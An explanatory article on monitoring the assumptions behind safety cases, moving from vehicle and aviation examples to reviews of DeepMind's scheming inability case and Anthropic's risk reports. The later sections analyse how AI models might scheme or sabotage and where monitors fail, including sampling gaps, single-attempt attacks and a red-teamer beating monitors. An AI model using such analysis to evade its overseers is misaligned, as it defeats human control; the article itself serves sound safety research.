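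Researchers seldom state their assumptions this carefully. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems. They found that most were informal and that those about sensing and perception were often underspecified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes using large general-purpose AI models to help draft monitoring rules from requirements and verification results.

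Next, engineers build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it. A monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that the assumption holds on 80 per cent of the occasions when the monitor outputs 0.8. Suppose that a monitor outputs 0.9 on 100 occasions, and the assumption holds on 82 of them. It outputs 0.6 on another 100, and the assumption holds on 70. Ruchkin and colleagues measure the errors in three ways:

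- The expected calibration error is the average gap between probability and frequency, here 0.09.
- The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.10.
- The conservative calibration error is the largest overestimate, here 0.08. In symbols, it is the maximum over p of p − Pr(A | M = p), where M is the monitor's output and A means that the assumption holds.

Ruchkin and colleagues introduced the conservative error because missed alarms are unsafe, unlike false alarms. A monitor that never overestimates has a conservative error of zero or less.

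To reduce these errors, they use Platt scaling, a standard technique that shifts and rescales the monitor's log-odds, log(m/(1 − m)), to fit past cases where engineers know whether the assumption held. A weight λ sets how heavily the fit penalises overconfidence. Setting λ to 0.5 penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, and higher values make the monitor more cautious.

Finally, a rule combines the monitors' outputs. If A₁ and A₂ must both hold, the simplest rule is to multiply the outputs, which is correct if the assumptions are independent and the monitors are perfectly calibrated. A weighted average can hide a failure. For example, outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 average 0.5 with equal weights, but their product is about 0.05. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a Bayesian update, which are both fitted to joint records of the monitors and assumptions. They proved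 error bounds for the product and the average, but only for two assumptions and under conditions that include a form of independence.

### When a failed assumption predicts danger

The combined probability is an estimate of whether the assumptions hold, but the people running a vehicle want to know whether it is safe. As Rushby's logical form showed, a system can stay safe after an assumption fails. For example, the manufacturer found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and none of those units had sent out false readings.

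Ruchkin and colleagues therefore require assumptions to be "safety-relevant", meaning that the system is seldom safe when they fail:

Pr(safe | assumptions fail) ≤ e₁ + e₂

Here e₁ accounts for safe behaviour that the model leaves out, and e₂ for safe behaviour that the model includes but the assumptions exclude. If the combined monitor's expected calibration error for the assumptions is e₃, its error as a predictor of safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. An assumption that is much too strict makes e₂ large, and the monitor then raises alarms in situations that are mostly safe.

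The limit on overestimates doesn't require safety relevance. The proof guarantees that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the probability that the system is safe is at least as high as the probability that the assumptions hold. If a monitor's estimate never exceeds the probability that the assumptions hold, it also never exceeds the probability that the system is safe.

### A car on a hill and a vehicle under water

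Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, a neural network drives an underpowered car out of a valley, and the car must roll back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A run counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. A₁ covers the combinations of starting position and sensor noise for which verification succeeded. A₂ is the assumption that the car moves as the model predicts on the gentler of two hills. The simulator chose the steeper hill half the time, which violated A₂. One monitor estimated the starting conditions from the observations, and the other tested whether the last six observations fitted the model. The researchers collected 196,449 samples from 2,002 runs.

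The second system was an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. It counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. A₁ concerns its current position and heading, and A₂ concerns its response to commands. Each run began with the vehicle heading towards the pipe and needing a sharp turn. In a third of the runs a fin could jam, which would violate A₂. The 194 runs produced 3,880 samples.

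The assumptions mattered for safety. When they failed, the car was safe only 18 per cent of the time and the underwater vehicle only 6 per cent.

The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety at λ = 0.5. "Error" is the expected calibration error and "overestimate" is the conservative error, both estimated by sorting outputs into ten bands. "Ranking" is the probability that the monitor scores a random safe moment higher than a random unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The ranking score helps identify monitors that are well calibrated but useless, such as one that always outputs the average.

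| Monitor | Car: error | Car: overestimate | Car: ranking | Underwater: error | Underwater: overestimate | Underwater: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ alone | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| A₂ alone | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
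| Bayesian update | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Every combination ranked situations better than either monitor alone. The product did well even without joint records, so separate teams could build and calibrate its parts. But in one band of outputs, the vehicle was safe 18 percentage points less often than the monitor indicated, which is a large overestimate for a safety system.

Raising λ to 0.8 removed the product's overestimates for the underwater vehicle but increased the expected error from 0.11 to 0.31. It barely helped for the car. The monitor for A₂ became more cautious on average but more overconfident when its output was above 0.9, where overconfidence does the most harm. Ruchkin and colleagues conclude that such monitors may work better as early warnings than as the final basis for deciding whether a system is safe.

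### Five assumptions at 97 per cent

Suppose that a safety case needs five assumptions, and its developers are 97 per cent confident in each. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all five hold is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

Unless the assumptions are known to be independent, their individual probabilities determine only a range for the probability that all five hold. The probability that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of the five failure probabilities, 5 × 0.03 = 0.15, so the probability that all hold is at least 0.85. It is at most 0.97, because all five together cannot be more likely to hold than any one of them.

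If each of five assumptions fails in three weeks out of 100, the number of weeks in which all five hold depends on how much the failures overlap. All five hold in 85 weeks if the failures never coincide, in about 86 if they are independent, and in 97 if they always coincide.

Assuming independence therefore gives a figure close to the worst case here, but the gap is larger in longer arguments. For twenty assumptions at 97 per cent each, the probability that all of them hold is 0.54 if they are independent, and can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.97 if they may be dependent.

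The most reassuring figure corresponds to a dangerous pattern in which every assumption fails at once in the three bad weeks. Simultaneous failure matters most for backups. If either of two sensors is enough and each works 97 per cent of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.09 per cent when their failures are independent. If they always fail together, the chance is 3 per cent, about 33 times as high. Anyone who combines confidence in redundant safeguards needs evidence that a single cause cannot disable them all.

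Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both multiplying confidences and adding doubts for safety cases in general. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they limit these rules to particular kinds of argument step, because both rules give a very low figure for any large argument and mostly ignore how its parts support one another. For example, two different tests of the same claim should increase confidence in it, but multiplication reduces it. Bloomfield and Rushby also treat the inputs as subjective judgements. A figure of 0.97 may come from fault records or only express an expert's belief.

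### Calibration when no catastrophe has been observed

Ruchkin and colleagues could calibrate their monitors because simulated vehicles fail often and without harm. An AI service with no observed catastrophic failures provides no such record. The company with the chatbot can still calibrate some of its monitors. Each morning, software could estimate the probability that staff will read every new flag within a day (A₂). Timestamps would show by the next day whether they had, and after a year the company would have 365 outcomes to compare with the estimates.

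This does not work for the catastrophe itself. Suppose that a service runs for 1,000 weeks, about 19 years, without one. If weeks are independent and conditions stay the same, a weekly risk of 0.3 per cent would still produce this record about one time in twenty. Two monitors that estimated the weekly risk at 0.1 per cent and one in a million would both look well calibrated. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a period without failures can be combined with subjective confidence to give a worst-case estimate of reliability, but that estimate still depends on subjective judgement.

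Confidence composition also loses its guarantees here. If reviewers fall behind in 20 separate weeks and a serious attacker appears in only one of them, the service is safe in 95 per cent of the weeks when A₂ fails. The limit on the expected error is then at least 0.95, which is useless. The limit on overestimates would still hold, but only with a proof that the assumptions are sufficient for safety, and the chatbot's case has only a trial with hired attackers. A combined probability for the chatbot would therefore estimate whether the assumptions hold, and nobody could say how closely that tracks the risk of a catastrophe.

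The company could hire new attackers without telling the reviewers and record how often the attackers get through. This would show how the safeguards perform during an attack, and the company could calibrate monitors against the results. The results would apply to real attackers only if they resemble the hired ones, so this test still relies on A₁.

A monitor's calibration can also become outdated. Li and colleagues give the example of a monitor whose confidence depends on operational data following the same distribution as its calibration data. If new kinds of users arrive, a monitor that was accurate last year may be overconfident now, so its calibration is another assumption to check.

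*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably assign an absolute probability to confidence in a safety case, but it says comparative judgements should be useful before deployment decisions. For instance, the company might conclude that it has much more reason to doubt A₁ than A₂, and spend next month's budget on better attackers instead of a faster queue.

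## How is a safety argument turned into a list of things to monitor?

The chatbot's safety case lists three assumptions, but a real safety case can contain hundreds of claims, and somebody has to decide which to monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) observe in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* that engineers often decide by judgement alone or use whatever data they already collect.

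Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposes choosing what to monitor by starting from the assumptions on which engineers based their confidence in the system. She adapted the idea from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. Collecting more data is not enough. Just before the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Shuttle programme. According to Leveson (2015) in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, none of them helped to predict the accident or showed that the programme was becoming more dangerous.

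### Leading indicators

Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or become dangerously weak, and that someone must act to prevent an accident. She places such indicators among four kinds of precaution. For the assumption that staff read each flag within a day (A₂), they might look like this:

- A shaping action keeps the assumption true. For example, the rota software refuses any leave that would leave too few reviewers on duty.
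- A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail. The company trains customer-support staff to read flags in an emergency.
- A signpost is a foreseeable change that calls for a planned response. A launch in a new country will bring more flags, so the company recalculates how many reviewers it needs before the launch.
- Assumption checking looks for changes that nobody planned. Every Monday, a manager looks at how long flags have been waiting.

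Leveson tried recording assumptions in this way for TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that traffic would never exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. They expected it might reach this density by 1990 and then not exceed it for 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on that figure, so someone has to compare it with actual traffic.

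Other assumptions concerned people. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The safety arrangements assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would follow TCAS in a conflict, and that airlines trained them to do so. The Swiss control centre had been breaking the staffing assumption at night for some time. One airline's training had also long failed to match the training assumption, and apparently nobody was checking it. Checking the night rota would have revealed the staffing problem before the collision.

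### Whether an assumption could fail

Engineers usually rank dangers by severity and likelihood, and may drop those that seem too unlikely. Leveson objects that the likelihood is often a guess, especially for new technology, software and human behaviour. One of her examples is the Boeing 787's lithium-ion battery, which was assumed to fail once in 10 million flight hours but failed twice in the first 52,000. At the assumed rate, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about one in 74,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three overheating events in fewer than 250,000 hours, at least 120 times the assumed rate.

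The estimate depended on an assumption about how the battery would fail. AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), a news report on the official investigation, reports that Boeing assumed a short circuit inside one cell would make only that cell vent and would not start a fire. Boeing gave no engineering justification for the assumption and did not consider what would happen if it was wrong. In the fire, one of the battery's eight cells short-circuited, and the overheating spread to the others.

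Leveson would therefore ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, which she calls its vulnerability. For the battery, engineers would ask whether heat could spread from one cell to the next. They can investigate that without estimating a probability. If heat could spread, they must protect against it or at least monitor it.

This replaces a scale of likelihoods with two categories, possible and impossible. Leveson concedes that plausibility can be seen as a proxy for likelihood, and she allows engineers to ignore events as far-fetched as a meteorite hitting an aircraft. She argues that a yes-or-no judgement leaves less room for error than a figure such as 0.00000035, but it also makes the list longer. She ranks the entries by the severity of the harm they could lead to. This ranking is less useful for a safety case about a single catastrophe, because the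 failure of nearly any assumption could lead to the same harm. For such a case, someone must still judge which assumptions are most likely to fail, or which are easiest to check.

### An alarm that moved with the problem

For every leading indicator, Leveson wants engineers to record the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it has failed. She recommends writing the response in advance because people tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with their other goals. For the same reason, she suggests that the person responsible may need to be independent of the project's managers.

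The Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, which released a cloud of toxic methyl isocyanate in 1984, had a suitable indicator for one of its safety assumptions. A refrigeration unit was supposed to keep the chemical cool, and an alarm was supposed to sound if the temperature rose. The plant switched the unit off, most likely to save money, and raised the alarm's threshold to match, which removed the chance of an early warning. An audit two years before the accident had also found that many safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, but Union Carbide did not make sure they were repaired.

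The alarm's original threshold was based on the assumption that the chemical stayed cold. Raising the threshold should have required a new argument that the chemical was safe at a higher temperature.

### Challenging each part of the argument

Leveson begins with hazards and works back to the assumptions behind the controls, while Hawkins and Ryan Conmy begin with the finished safety case. Before launch, engineers go through each element of its claims, evidence and context and ask what could undermine it in operation. They write each answer as a challenge and name the counter-evidence that would support it. They then decide what to monitor, which criterion to judge it by, and which trigger will show that the counter-evidence exists.

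The method's main example is a self-driving car whose software has to detect objects on the road. One of its nine entries runs as follows:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Element of the argument | The object detection component meets its safety requirement |
| Challenge | Its performance on the road does not meet the requirement |
| Counter-evidence | Measurements of detection performance in operation |
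| Monitor | Missed pedestrian detections across the fleet |
| Criterion | Misses per 1,000 miles |
| Trigger | The rate exceeds the rate in testing by 10 per cent |

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy chose 10 per cent because the software had comfortably exceeded the requirement in tests. For example, if it missed 10 detections per 1,000 miles in tests and the requirement allows 15, the trigger is 11, which leaves time to investigate before the car breaches the requirement.

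The entry doesn't include a method for counting the misses. They are hard to count because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no record of the failure. One solution is to compare redundant sensors. If the camera misses a person whom two other sensors detect, the car can still brake, and its software can log the miss.

Other entries need only a procedure. Their triggers include a camera calibration more than six months old and a car running an unapproved version of the software.

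After a trigger, engineers assess which parts of the safety case are affected. If they can rebut the challenge, for instance because other sensors compensate for the misses, they record the rebuttal in the safety case. Otherwise they have to act. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method but do not test whether it prevents accidents, and they leave independent case studies to later work. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a related method on a system that assists automated vehicles in construction zones.

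### Safety performance indicators

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of the standard UL 4600, requires this kind of monitoring for vehicles that operate without human supervision. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard requires safety performance indicators. The engineer Philip Koopman, whom the paper cites as the standard's author, defines such an indicator as an empirical measurement that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case".

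A measurement is a safety performance indicator only if it has a threshold and is tied to a safety claim. If a camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, that figure becomes an indicator only when the safety case specifies how many misses the other sensors can make up for. Ride smoothness is not an indicator unless a safety claim depends on it.

If M is the measurement, c the threshold and C the claim, the indicator works in one direction:

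M > c ⇒ not C

Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even when its indicator stays within the threshold, for example because the measurement misses some failures.

The car example fits this rule if engineers attach the indicator to a narrower claim than the safety requirement, that the software performs about as well on the road as it did in tests. Performance can cross the 10 per cent trigger and still meet the requirement, but a rate of 11 misses falsifies the narrower claim. Engineers must then find out whether the requirement still holds without that claim.

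UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators, such as collisions, on their own. It also requires leading indicators, which are meant to predict harm. Unexpected activations of a fail-safe are a leading indicator. Suppose a car has two computers so that one can take over if the other fails, and its designers assume about one computer failure a year. If one computer fails every ten minutes, passengers may notice nothing, but the chance that both fail together is far higher than assumed in the safety case.

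### From a crossed threshold to a change in risk

A crossed threshold shows which claim is in doubt, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, notes that runtime monitoring typically shows whether a constraint holds without quantifying the probability of failure. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects each indicator to a model of how accidents happen, in which an initiating event leads to an accident unless barriers stop it. Each barrier has some probability of working. Measurements update these probabilities, and the model recalculates the probability of an accident. Each indicator also has a specified exposure, the number of hours or operations over which to count.

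Their example, with illustrative numbers, is an aircraft that taxis itself, using a neural network to follow the runway's centre line. If the network can't see the markings, a backup is supposed to disengage it. The backup worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 0.75. The indicator allows at most two failures in 10 taxi operations under the same conditions.

Suppose that operators later delay the disengagement so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. Judged by the original rule, it now fails in four of 10 operations. The updated reliability is

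(24 + 6)/(32 + 10) ≈ 0.71

The estimated chance of obscured markings also rises, from 0.05 to 0.067. The modeled probability of running off the side of the runway then rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, about 1.5 times the approved baseline. Both figures fall in the same "low" category of a standard aviation risk matrix, so a manager who looked only at the category would see no change. When operators also delay the emergency braking, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the baseline, which exceeds the target even if no aircraft has left the runway.

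Denney and Pai insist on counting failures by the original rule even after operators have relaxed it. The Bhopal plant instead moved its alarm threshold and judged readings against the new one.

However, the calculation wrongly counts the six other taxi operations both as successes for the backup and as operations in which the markings were visible. If the markings were visible, the aircraft did not need the backup. Without those six operations, the reliability is 24/36, or 0.67, and the risk from obscured markings rises by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 1.5. The exposure should include only occasions that test a safeguard, so an AI company would make the same mistake if it counted every week without an attack as a success for its safeguards.

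### An illustration for a chatbot

Suppose the hypothetical company claims its safeguards stop novices from getting serious help with a crime. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build an example around a similar claim in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, and they define novices as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The table below illustrates Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's procedure by applying it to the invented chatbot. All the thresholds in the table are made up.

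| Element of the argument | Challenge | Counter-evidence | Monitor and criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices need at least three days to get past the refusals (A₁) | Someone publishes an easier method | Faster successes in new trials | Hours that hired novices need with the latest methods, tested monthly | Under 60 hours |
| The assistant flags every attacker on the first day | Attackers use wording that it misses | Test attacks without a flag | Misses in 20 test attacks a month | Any miss |
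| Staff read each flag within a day (A₂) | Flags arrive faster than staff can read them | Old unread flags | Age of the oldest unread flag, checked hourly | 18 hours |
| People whose accounts the company has closed do not return (A₃) | They open new free accounts | Familiar devices on new accounts | Share of closed accounts whose device reappears within 30 days | Over 1 per cent |
| The company tested the version now in use | An engineer updates the model or the assistant | An untested version | Version numbers, checked at every update | Any mismatch |
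| People reach the chatbot only through the company's website | The company offers it through another firm's app | A new channel in the product plans | Product plans, checked weekly | Any approved plan |
| Novices do not get serious help (the whole claim) | A novice gets it | A confirmed case | Test attacks on the whole system, and reports from users and police | Any case |

The first trigger follows the same reasoning as the car's 10 per cent. Novices needed at least 72 hours in the trial, and the company may take 48 hours to close an account, with one day for the assistant to raise a flag and another for staff to read it. A trigger at 60 hours gives a warning while accounts are still being closed before attackers have enough time. The 18-hour trigger for unread flags leaves six of the 24 hours to find another reviewer. If that trigger went off every afternoon, a manager might be tempted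 to raise it to 36 hours, which would repeat the mistake made at Bhopal.

As written, A₃ assumes that no attacker returns, so a single returning attacker would falsify it. A trigger of 1 per cent makes sense only if the company rewrites the assumption and shows that its safety case still holds if that many return. The monitor will also miss anyone who returns on a new device, so a reading below 1 per cent doesn't prove that A₃ holds.

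The entry about the website is a signpost in Leveson's sense, because the company can anticipate a new channel and reconsider the safety case before launch. For every entry, the company would also need to name a responsible person and write down what to do if the threshold is crossed.

### Assumptions that nobody thought of

The main objection to all these methods is that they find only the assumptions and challenges that somebody thought of. Ratiu and colleagues raise this objection to safety performance indicators, saying that any set of indicators may be insufficient for a complex system in an open world.

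In several accidents, however, people had known about the assumption that failed. Ariane 5's project partners had agreed on the assumption, the US Army had data showing the Patriot's error, and Bhopal's auditors had reported the broken safety devices. Monitoring could have helped in these cases without anyone having to identify a new assumption. But investigators look for warnings that people ignored, so such warnings may seem more common in accident reports than they are.

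A structured search can also find assumptions that people would otherwise miss. Leveson's hazard analysis, STPA, considers four ways a control action can be unsafe: nobody takes it when it is needed, someone takes it when it is harmful, it comes at the wrong time, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. For example, the closure of an attacker's account might end too soon because staff reopen the account after an appeal, which no entry in the chatbot's table covers.

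Leveson reports a trial of a method based on STPA at a drinking-water treatment plant. The method identified 43 warning signs, of which the plant was already using only six. Staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. The trial does not show whether the method prevented accidents or how many warning signs it missed.

Language models can widen the search further by generating challenges, called defeaters, but someone must still judge them. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites an earlier study in which two safety experts reviewed such challenges and showed little agreement about their quality. The paper proposes automating the assessment as well.

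Human-written challenges have problems too. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found several in the literature that were too vague to use, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard form that records what would trigger each challenge, how to monitor it and what risk remains. They warn that a developer could still fill in forms for minor challenges and leave out the serious ones, which would make a weak safety case look thoroughly tested.

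Ratiu and colleagues propose another partial remedy, meta-SPIs, which are indicators that check whether the other indicators are working. One of them raises an alarm when a loss occurs even though every lower-level indicator was within its threshold. In the chatbot's table, this would happen if a test attack on the whole system succeeded while the first six entries looked normal. The company would know that its list was incomplete, even if nobody had imagined the cause. Leveson recommends a similar review after any accident that the indicators failed to predict, which should include finding out why the missing indicator was never on the list.

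The proposal relies on learning from failures, but with catastrophic misuse, the first real failure may be the catastrophe. Test attacks can reveal a gap earlier and without harm, but only if testers try an attack that the safeguards don't stop.

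## Which deployment assumptions do published AI safety cases make?

Frontier AI developers have published few safety arguments detailed enough for outsiders to identify the assumptions. The exceptions include Google DeepMind's argument about one of its models and Anthropic's risk reports, and outside reviewers have examined parts of both.

### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a scheming model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, roughly the ability to work out what it is and how people are running it, and to use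 that knowledge. With H for severe harm, T for stealth and W for awareness, the argument is:

H → (T ∧ W)

¬T ∨ ¬W

therefore ¬H

The arrow means "requires" and ¬ means "not". The second line is true if the model lacks either ability. DeepMind tested for both, with five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on most of them.

The tests concern the model, but the first step of DeepMind's argument also depends on the deployment. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, and it assumed that AI would face oversight at least as strong. If the oversight of AI is weaker, a less skilled model could do severe harm, and poor results on the stealth tests would no longer rule that out.

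DeepMind's researchers raised this doubt themselves, noting that an AI can act faster than people, has more opportunities to do harm, and may produce more code than reviewers can check. They added that a company might save money by overseeing it less. They still expected the case to hold in the near future.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's scheming inability safety case (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails, so they described a realistic deployment themselves. It had eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.

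The other components can give the model capabilities it lacks on its own. A model that cannot otherwise determine where it is running may learn this from its instructions, or over many sessions if it has memory. Software that splits a job into many harmless-looking steps can hide a plan that the model could not hide alone.

The reviewers also could not establish whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. DeepMind limited the case to "immediate successors" within four months, but gave no measurable sign that the case had expired. Developers are trying to improve planning and situational awareness to make models more useful, so the company's ordinary work undermines the assumption that its models lack these abilities.

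Barrett and colleagues challenge the claim about oversight by citing accidents. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and neither company faced a saboteur. But the CrowdStrike update shows that a very damaging change can pass ordinary checks even when nobody is hiding anything, and a scheming model could make sabotage look like such a mistake.

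DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from the company. One complaint in the review is that the case never defines severe harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an earlier paper by DeepMind researchers, states that deciding which harms are severe is "the purview of society".

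How much the gaps matter depends on the case's purpose. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. They also praised it as unusually explicit and attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field.

One proposal is to limit the safety case's claim to an environment with specified oversight, and to treat the case as inapplicable wherever that oversight is missing. This would let a company monitor whether the oversight assumption holds. For example, the company could specify that a person reviews every code change an AI proposes, and then count the changes nobody reviewed.

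### Anthropic's thirteen load-bearing claims

Anthropic publishes what it calls risk reports, which contain the claims, evidence and assumptions of a safety case. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. For each, it describes the threat, the models' abilities and the safeguards, then gives an overall judgement.

Sabotage is when an AI uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions. Anthropic judged this risk to be "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with persistent dangerous goals, that its tests had found no such goals, and that the model could not have hidden them. It also argued that the model was too weak at covert reasoning and long-term planning to get a complex plan past the company's safeguards.

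Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, research and security, with and without a human operator. An automatic monitor checked at least 10 per cent of prompts from most users of the company's coding tool, and people reviewed code before it entered shared codebases. For outside customers, Anthropic monitored for sabotage only through voluntary reports.

Sampling works much better against repeated sabotage than against a single act. If a monitor checked a random 10 per cent of actions and recognised all the sabotage it saw, its chance of missing every act would be 90 per cent for one act and about 10 per cent for 22. Anthropic therefore claimed only that it would probably detect a model that attempted many suspicious actions.

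The report then lists thirteen "load-bearing" claims, each with circumstances that could undermine it. Among these circumstances are:

- A new model scores over 60 per cent on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing.
- A model works in a setting where sabotage is a clear danger, and fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of its behaviour.
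- Developers train a new model with at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as its predecessor.
- A model does nearly all the important work in a critical safety function, and no expert routinely reviews it in enough depth.

This is close to what Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask for, because it pairs parts of the argument with counter-evidence and sometimes with a number. But some of the numbers are far above Opus 4.6's results. It succeeded on SHADE-Arena 18 per cent of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, so a later model could triple that rate and still score below the 60 per cent threshold. Another entry on the list applies when a new method more than halves a model's failure rate on a sabotage test. Since Opus 4.6 failed 82 per cent of the time, this entry would apply at a success rate above 59 per cent, which is nearly the same threshold. Anthropic acknowledges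 that no single test is enough to determine whether a model has become much better at sabotage.

Only three of the thirteen claims are about who relies on the model or watches it, and their triggers are hard to apply. The threshold of 25 staff counts people who can see what the model does, even if none of them looks. Another claim is that no major government relies on Claude in a way that lets the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Its trigger is credible evidence of such use, but Anthropic writes that it has limited visibility into how governments use its models. The assumption could therefore fail long before the company learned of it.

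### A conclusion that outlived its evidence

In May 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed another part of the February report, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of its own staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

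METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

So the conclusion was probably right even though the argument was inadequate. The later evidence supported keeping the model in use, but it could not have justified the release, because nobody had it then. A lack of public reports is also reassuring only if people would notice the automation of a field and make it public, which is less certain for work inside a company.

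### The reports of April and August

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company used widely but released to only a few customers. Anthropic separately assesses whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether it would succeed, since harm requires both. It concluded that the risk was very low, but higher than for earlier models.

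The company's analysis left out risks from outside use because so few customers had access. The February report covered eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, including sabotage inside governments and other AI companies. The April report covers six, so a general release would need a new argument.

A second assumption is that staff will keep using models in the same ways. It emerged from an exercise in which Anthropic's auditors failed to detect a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The company explained that the bad behaviour did not appear in the ways its staff used models at the time. Such a model would therefore do no harm of that kind unless internal use changed, for example through a new tool. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the behaviour when it occurred, which gives some protection. But because it monitors behaviour, it would raise an alarm only after a change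 in use had brought out the problem.

The monitoring also relies on keeping its weaknesses secret from the model. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking it, and the monitors caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit such weaknesses without being told about them, partly because the model did not mention the most important ones when asked to guess. A simple way to monitor this assumption would be to ask later models the same question.

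Anthropic further expects that a model which attacks at all will probably attack more than once, giving the monitors several chances. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and for large n it is then about 37 per cent. Anthropic concludes that even this model would more probably attack either never or at least twice. Those two outcomes together have a 63 per cent chance, but no attack accounts for 37 per cent and two or more attacks for only 26 per cent. Among models that attack at all, about 58 per cent would attack exactly once, and the share is higher still if p is lower. The calculation therefore supports relying on repeated attempts only for models with p above 1/n.

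The April report's section on observations that could change the assessment is one paragraph long, whereas the February report listed thirteen claims. The section says that many findings could make the analysis inapplicable and that Anthropic will probably redo it for new training runs that could change the result, but it sets no thresholds.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its risk report that month also disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored, according to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

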